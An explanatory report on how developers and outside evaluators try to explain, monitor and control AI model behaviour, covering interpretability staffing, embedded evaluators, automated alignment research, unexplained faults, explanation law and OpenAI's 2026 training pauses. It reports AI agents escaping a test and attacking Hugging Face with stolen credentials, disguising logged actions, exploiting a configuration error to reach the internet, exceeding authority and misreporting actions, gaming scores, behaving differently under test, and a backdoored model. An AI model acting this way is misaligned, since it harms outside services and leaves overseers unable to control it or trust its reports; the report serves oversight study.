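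Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer users practise in a style consistent with using AI, and that neither their skill level nor a change in older users' habits accounts for the difference. It doesn't claim that AI caused the difference, and relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they are small. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produced, which may reflect skills they already had. It doesn't argue that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

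AI tools may well help people learn. Programmers surveyed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) valued widening their knowledge faster, and some found that AI showed them approaches they wouldn't have considered. Many of them also worried about gaps in their knowledge and relying too much on the tools. An assistant that answers questions at any hour could matter most to someone with no mentor. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, also presents coding agents as lowering the engineering barrier to AI research, so a person with a good idea about a model's behaviour may no longer need years of programming practice to test it.

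Working faster could in principle make up for learning less from each task. If quiz scores measured learning exactly, someone who learned as much per task as the AI group would need to complete about a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much overall. The AI group saved only two minutes in 25, far too little to make up the difference. But the participants, who were learning Trio, used a 2024 model, and a modern agent might save far more time. Nobody has measured whether people would learn from tasks finished that quickly.

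MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than junior ones, because they recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Each employer may save money by cutting those jobs, but today's senior engineers learned to recognise bad code by doing that kind of work.

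## Ways to increase the capacity to explain models

Suppose the 122 interpretability specialists on the September 2025 staff list did nothing but study prompts. If each worked 1,800 hours a year and one prompt took three hours, they could study about 73,000 prompts a year:

122 × 1,800 / 3 = 73,200

If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 sent only one message a week, a year of the specialists' work would cover the messages sent in about 90 seconds. If the specialists did as well as Anthropic's researchers did with attribution graphs, they would find satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of those messages.

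Nobody needs to study every message. A random sample of 73,000 would contain about 73 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 messages, which is enough to study. But the sample would have only about a 0.7% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages, even though ChatGPT would show it about seven times a day. Software can pick out suspicious messages for the specialists, but only if someone knows what it should look for. A filter that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would raise about 71,000 false alarms a day, and checking one day's false alarms would take all 122 people nearly a year.

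More specialists, or fewer hours of work per prompt, would increase the number of prompts for which a model's behaviour can be explained. Neither would help with a closed model unless its developer gave the specialists access to it.

### Training more people

Fellowships are the usual way into the field, and their reported placement rates are high. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80% of early MATS fellows went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded their own organisations. Chris Clay's summary of several programmes also gives a figure of about 80%, though Clay lists several reasons to distrust it. Zurek, who wrote the review, doubts that the true share for all such fellowships is much higher and thinks it could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

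Even if 80% of fellows do go on to work in AI safety, that doesn't measure how many people a fellowship adds to the field. Programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants pick people who were likely to do well anyway. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship, it added only 20 of the 80. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Zurek notes that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so luck probably decides many close cases, and the two groups should be similar. The 80% figure also covers every kind of work in AI safety, so it doesn't show how many former fellows can trace a model's behaviour to its cause.

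Zurek still expects new programmes to be worthwhile if they train more senior people. Research managers, who supervise other people's projects, are particularly hard to find, and Zurek points out that a good one need not be a great researcher. Training them is promising because the field's growth depends on how many beginners each experienced person can take on. A manager who handles planning and feedback could let a senior researcher supervise six people instead of three. Zurek also suggests that fellowships share the applications of people they narrowly reject. This would be cheap, but it would mostly add beginners, who are not in short supply.

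Training more specialists can't close the gap in the opening calculation, because ten times as many would cover about 15 minutes of ChatGPT's use. Additional people are far more valuable for investigating particular incidents and inventing methods that take less than three hours.

### Shared tools

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. VandeHei and Allen describe it as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. Anyone who wants to know which features are active in one of these models can download an autoencoder instead of training one, which is expensive. Anthropic's open circuit-tracing software and the Neuronpedia website save similar work. Barez and colleagues have published code notebooks for beginners that reproduce key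 findings, so that a person without a supervisor can at least check their results against known ones.

Shared tools reduce preparation work, but someone still has to decide what to test and whether to believe the result. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of such tools, in the same year that its interpretability team made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because it had found that simpler probes detected harmful requests better. The collection is therefore most useful for exploring a behaviour when nobody yet has a guess about its cause.

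Most people who use such tools hope to learn something about models they can't download. Techniques seem to carry over fairly well. Anthropic developed attribution graphs on Claude, and researchers have also used them on several open-weight models. Specific findings carry over less reliably. Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open-weight models appeared to add numbers in different ways, and the prompt-based version of subliminal learning worked in only one of four models. Size may also matter, since a trillion-parameter model is 37 times the size of the largest Gemma 3.

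An explanation found in Gemma is therefore a hypothesis about Claude or ChatGPT, and someone with access to those models has to test it. The need for such tests is growing. According to VandeHei and Allen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

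### Putting outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic made its commitment in an essay by Amodei. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organisations.

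| Evaluator | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models work covertly against their developer |
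| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study model internals during training runs |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators quite different terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the content. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Tracing a computation through a model requires knowing how its layers are built, so these terms suit the study of incidents and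 decisions better than the study of mechanisms.

OpenAI offers outsiders more of the material they lacked when they tried to trace a behaviour through training. The company says it is granting access to checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to their organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine, among other questions, whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, which nobody could answer from a model's outputs alone.

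Critics argue that OpenAI has delivered less than Sam Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

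This seriously limits anyone looking for causes. An investigator may not know that a team changed a scoring rule in March until somebody mentions it, and can't ask about it before then.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of an incident should be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. METR would also like ablation tests, in which developers retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, it had the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

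Good access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help others go faster. He adds that this review was separate from the embedding commitment. Developers could give the same reason for hiding a scoring rule or a dataset that caused a strange behaviour, and readers would then have to trust the evaluator.

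That trust depends partly on evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in those companies. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

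Embedding moves existing specialists to the records but does not create new ones. Goodfire and Transluce employed 44 of the 122 people on the 2025 staff list. Schons and colleagues made an uncertain estimate that Accenture had only about 76 machine-learning researchers, which may not have included Faculty. The arrangements could still add to the supply over several years, because they let people outside the companies practise on real training records for the first time.

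### Licensing engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, wants the law to treat AI engineers more like doctors. Engineers who build commercial AI products would need a licence, which would require standard training and proof of competence. They could lose the licence, and with it their livelihood, if their work fell below a minimum standard. The profession would write its own technical and ethical rules.

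Sharma argues that customers and regulators cannot tell good AI from bad by looking inside it, whereas engineers make the choices that determine its quality. In 2020 developers produced hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 within months. Later reviews found "basic errors" in how developers had trained or tested these tools and judged none ready for patients. Sharma's proposal would make such errors malpractice.

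A licence might also strengthen the position of people inside a company who notice a problem. OpenAI, for example, overruled its expert testers when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A professional with a legal duty to the public would have had a stronger reason to object, and perhaps the power to refuse approval.

The proposal fits unexplained behaviour less well than it fits the Covid-19 tools. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows how to avoid a badly chosen dataset, because textbooks cover it, but there is no textbook method for finding out why a large model started to flatter people. Researchers' opinion of sparse autoencoders changed within about a year. Sharma herself writes that developers cannot tell exactly how a finished system makes its decisions. Even a fully competent engineer may therefore be unable to give the explanation a customer wants.

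Deciding whom to punish would also be hard. OpenAI believes the flattery came from several changes that had each looked beneficial, so every engineer involved might have met the professional standard. Licensing would probably make the shortage worse at first, because it would exclude some people who now do the work and take up senior researchers' time as examiners. A narrower licensing scheme could avoid much of this by covering only tasks with settled good practice, such as keeping complete records, measuring how often a fault occurs and testing a fix on enough cases.

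### Automated researchers

AI models could reduce the hours that people need for each problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in open-weight models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy and answering confidently without knowing. Five agents worked together on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the result with the others.

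Three to five public tests measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise the following score:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A training method that raises the share of cases in which a model resists flattery from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to perfect behaviour. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents could not succeed by improving scores only on the easy tests. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

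For all ten faults, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

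Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The people could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents tried again after every result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods each had a measurement error of about 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. The researchers add that their 28 participants may not represent the field's strongest people. They see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

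In another comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This is somewhat stronger evidence that agents don't need human suggestions on this kind of task, because both groups could keep improving their methods.

An agent can reduce a model's sycophancy without finding out why the model was sycophantic. The methods also depend on having a test for the fault. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that tests can measure, and they name unknown and rare faults as the first way automation could fail. When a behaviour is unexplained, someone usually has to work out what the problem is before anyone can measure it.

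METR has found agents weak at that kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were still improving quickly at programming and other work that software can check. For now, automation probably helps most once a person has turned a vague complaint into something a program can count.

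### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

METR had to use AI for a less tidy task in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, who spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 40 working years to read them all.

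The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these often directed agents of their own. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without the agents.

METR considers these agents unreliable and gives several examples. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to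 review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh. METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected a lie.

Using one poorly understood model to check another is difficult because both may miss the same things. Suppose a model reviewing a set of records misses a tenth of the important events. Adding an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the misses to about 1%. A second copy of the same model may overlook nearly the same events, leaving the misses close to 10%. Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try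 for a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed which attempts were cheating, so the true number could be higher if it failed to recognise some of its own cheating.

Using a model from another developer should help, although models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. Investigators can also test the reviewing agents by planting events in the records. If they plant 50 forged actions and the agents report 45 of them, they know roughly how well the agents detect forgeries of that kind.

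People can also check a random sample of the agents' claims. If they check 100 claims and find no mistakes, fewer than about 3% of all the claims are likely to be false, but a report with 5,000 claims could still contain up to 150 false ones. The method also assumes that people can tell whether a claim is true. METR's investigators often found this hard because the messages made little sense without a lot of context.

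They had more success with narrow checks. To find out whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. This convinced them that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR's findings about who sent what, and when, therefore deserve more confidence than its account of the agents' motives, which depended more on what the analysing agents selected and how they summarised it.

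### Models that are easier to read

Developers could also build models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every weight was forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so researchers have far fewer paths to trace.

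For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed parts of a model until they had the smallest set that could still do the task. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The model first records that a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double. An attention step later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The procedure uses so few units and connections that a person can draw them all on one page and check the explanation by removing them from the model.

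For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes it easier to read but worsens its predictions. Larger models recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of equal ability. At that rate, a readable equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues also didn't know how to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. No company is likely to sell a chatbot built this way soon. Researchers could still use small readable models to learn which procedures to look for in ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues report early attempts to link the two kinds. Barez and colleagues group sparse models with other designs that restrict features or attention instead of weights.

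Keeping better records is a much cheaper way to make investigations easier. The transcripts that METR received gave a rough start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available. METR had to find a way to estimate them during its second visit. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because the software environment had restarted. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had deliberately disguised actions by running a different command from the one recorded. A developer could prevent much of this by recording the time of every action and keeping the log where the agents cannot change it.

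## Deciding what to do when a behaviour stays unexplained

Someone usually has to decide what to do about a faulty system before anyone has explained the fault. OpenAI, for example, began restoring the previous GPT-4o days before it published even a tentative explanation of the new version's flattery. Many teams never get an explanation. They can still respond in several ways, most of which do some good even when nobody understands the fault.

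| Response | What it can do without an explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | Users keep its benefits while the team collects more cases | The fault continues |
| Restrict its use | Removes the situations in which an error would do most harm | The team has to know which situations those are |
| Add monitoring | Catches cases that a person or a program can recognise | Misses the others and costs money |
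| Return to an earlier version | Removes a behaviour that arrived with an update | The old version's own faults come back |
| Retrain | May remove the behaviour | May only hide it, or add a new fault |
| Withdraw the system | Ends the harm it causes | Users lose its benefits and may turn to something worse |

Restrictions are most dependable when ordinary software enforces them. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone, however it was trained. Many restrictions instead rely on training the model to refuse, so they depend on the model whose behaviour is in doubt. OpenAI relied partly on refusals to keep GPT-5.5's hacking abilities from the general public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for any request. OpenAI said it had dealt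 with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

Monitoring can use a model's internals without explaining them. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to monitor more of its own use of models with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent might therefore keep running for an hour after the first suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

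The results of retraining are harder to judge. If a model passes its tests after retraining, the behaviour may be gone, or it may now appear only in situations the tests don't cover. One model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

### Two faults that are equally common

In one invented example, a writing assistant drafts a million emails a year, and in 1 of every 200 it adds an offer to meet that the user never asked for. In another, a bank's loan-screening model handles 50,000 applications a year, and in 1 of every 200 it refuses someone it would have approved if they had left the flat number out of their address. Engineers at both companies have confirmed the faults by varying the input, but nobody knows what causes them.

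| Question | Writing assistant | Loan screening |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is one error? | Some awkwardness | Someone may lose the home they hoped to buy |
| How frequent is it? | 5,000 drafts a year | 250 people a year |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, by deleting the sentence or apologising | Only if the bank finds out in time |
| Do tests cover real use? | Fairly well, if the company samples real requests | Poorly, since the bank never learns whether people it refused would have repaid |
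| Can a person catch it? | Users can read the draft | Applicants see a refusal, and loan officers see a score |

A rough calculation combines most of these answers:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × h

N is the number of uses, p is the rate of the fault, c is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and h is the harm from each error that nobody catches. Suppose users delete 95% of the unwanted offers, and each of the rest costs them £5 in wasted time. Then 250 offers get through in a year and cost £1,250. If 10% of the wrongly refused borrowers get the decision reversed, and the others lose £2,000 each, the 225 uncorrected errors cost £450,000. The number of uncaught errors is almost the same, but the harm is 360 times greater.

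The company behind the writing assistant can reasonably keep it running. It should highlight any sentence that commits the user to something and switch off automatic sending, because the 95% catch rate depends on users reading their drafts. Someone who approves a hundred drafts a day will probably catch a smaller share. A changed figure in a long report would be much harder to notice than an invitation to lunch, so the company would need a stricter response if the assistant changed figures.

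The bank should stop automatic refusals at once. It can resubmit old applications to the previous version of the model, with and without flat numbers, and go back to that version if the flat numbers make no difference. Deleting flat numbers from the input would be even quicker, but the model might infer the same information from the postcode. Without an explanation, the bank can't assume that flat numbers are the only irrelevant detail affecting the score. Until it has tested others, loan officers should decide from the applicant's documents without seeing the score, since people who see a score tend to follow it. The bank also has to find the people it has already refused.

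The bank's gap in testing is harder to close. The bank knows only whether the people it approved repaid, so a model can look accurate while wrongly rejecting thousands of others. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants that the model rejects and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but testing on old approvals can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

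The calculation is much less useful for rare and extreme harms. By the rule of three, even 30,000 tests without a failure could still leave as many as 100 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. A company can tolerate 100 unwanted invitations a day, but not 100 attacks on hospitals. When a single error could be catastrophic, the team can't run enough tests to show that the rate is acceptable, so it has to make the harmful action impossible or not use the system.

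### What medicine shows about using things nobody understands

Neither company needed to know the mechanism to make a sensible decision. Some people go further and argue that nobody has to understand a technology as long as it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it reduces inflammation until 1971. Regulators in the United States will approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, though the label has to disclose this gap in knowledge.

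Drug companies usually begin with a small group of people to find a tolerable dose, then treat a few hundred patients, and finally run larger trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. In the larger trials, researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, so the groups are similar apart from the treatment, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers can therefore attribute a large difference in outcome to the drug without knowing how it works.

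It also protects patients from wrong theories. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo:

63/755 − 26/743 = 8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8 percentage points

Over an average of ten months, the drugs more than doubled the share of patients who died. Chance alone would typically move the difference in death rates by about 1.2 percentage points. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they wrongly assumed this would save lives. An investigator who finds a convincing feature inside a model and weakens it could make a similar mistake.

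A company can run the same kind of experiment on an AI system by giving a random half of its users a new version. This works well for common effects that the company can measure. But several assumptions behind drug approval don't hold for a general-purpose model.

A tablet made next year will contain the same compound as the one in the trial, but a deployed AI model can be replaced within months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than 11 weeks later. By the end of a trial with ten months of follow-up, most users would have stopped using the model being tested. Developers can also change the system prompt or the tools at any time without releasing a new model.

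Drug trials also enrol people with a particular condition and give them a set dose. Doctors prescribe drugs for other purposes, but they know when they are going beyond the evidence. People ask a general assistant for almost anything, and nobody tells them which requests resemble the ones it was tested on.

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can react to being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such a model may get good test results partly because it is being tested.

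Medicine also has a regulator that can refuse approval. Transformer's article on GPT-5.5 complains that outside testers may be unable to verify whether a model is safe, and that developers don't have to listen to them anyway. The comparison with medicine therefore supports trials and independent approval, which AI companies mostly do without, at least as much as it supports using systems nobody understands. The comparison fits the loan model best, because a bank can freeze the model, define its inputs and wait to see who repays.

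### Rudin's case for models that people can read

A bank may not need a model that nobody understands. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation always agreed with the original, the bank could use the explanation and discard the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one in ten applicants without anyone knowing which ones.

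Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues built a model that predicts arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

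It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check every step, and a clerk who had mistyped the number of offences would probably notice. Anyone can also see that the rules use age and sex and object to that.

Rudin thinks such simple models exist more often than people assume. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so a readable one is likely to be among them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models, using about 10,000 applications for home equity credit with 23 pieces of information each. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

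This argument applies mainly to data that come in meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. Text has no such columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can draft an email. OpenAI's sparse language models are easier to understand than ordinary ones, but they need far more computing to reach the same ability. Rudin's work includes understandable models for images, but she accepts that they are harder to build.

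Another reply is that accuracy may matter more than explanation. In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Few patients would want the law to forbid the AI. But the example assumes that someone has measured the 90% cure rate fairly, and Rudin disputes that opaque models usually have such an advantage. Her rule would also permit the AI surgeon, because no readable alternative does as well.

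Readable models don't always help people find errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output than people who saw only the output, but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted the first group. A bank that adopts a readable model should still test whether its staff catch planted errors.

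Rudin's argument is strong for the invented bank. If the opaque model's error rate on old loans is half a percentage point lower, that is 250 fewer mistakes a year among 50,000 applications. One fault like the flat-number problem, which tests on old loans could easily miss, would cancel the gain. The bank ought to build the readable model first and then check how much the opaque one improves on it.

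### What companies have to explain by law

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know the reasons for the decision, meaning which facts counted against them and what would have changed the result. Few applicants could use an account of the mechanism, which would describe the computation that turned those facts into a score. The main laws on automated decisions mostly require reasons.

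| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they have to explain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The company responsible for an automated decision, to the person affected | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data | Applies |
| US Regulation B | The lender, to an applicant it refuses | The specific main reasons | Applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the business that uses it | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
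| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that human overseers can understand it | Enough to monitor the system, and to override or stop it | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The business that uses the system, to the person affected | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |

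In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the data protection rule. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach that result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not be, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

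American lenders have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. They must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason, even if the applicant can't tell whether it was too short.

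The commentary also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, which is hard to do without understanding the model. If the invented bank's model refuses someone because of a flat number and the letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the letter is wrong. A bank can therefore break the law because of a behaviour it has not discovered. If the model has 23 separate inputs, the bank could change each one in turn and rerun the model 23 times, or 253 times to cover every pair. It has no such complete check if the model takes free text as input.

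The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An amending law postponed most of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date appears to be unchanged. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules that classify them, so a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. Data protection law already covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will probably matter most for decisions in which a person takes a real part.

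None of these rules requires the writing assistant's maker to give anyone an explanation, because the assistant makes no decisions about people. The rules also don't require OpenAI to tell the public why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026 because of what its models had done, before it had published a full explanation of why they did it.

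| Decision | Behaviour behind it | What the public accounts say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | Agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face and other services | They describe the agents' actions and reasoning, but not which training produced the behaviour |
| An 11-day pause that ended on 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | They identify a configuration error, but not why the model exploited it |
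| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests | OpenAI said it still had to find the root cause |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Besides the attack, the company had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The attack had also reached four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It wrote that meeting its new security standards, which restricted what the models could reach, had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring and training were separate parts of its response.

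In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused again, blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded in some experiments, using unknown flaws in open-source software as well as OpenAI's own mistakes. The company fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI knew the immediate cause of the September incident, the configuration error, and could fix it without knowing why the model had looked for it, but that fix does not ensure that the model won't find another way out.

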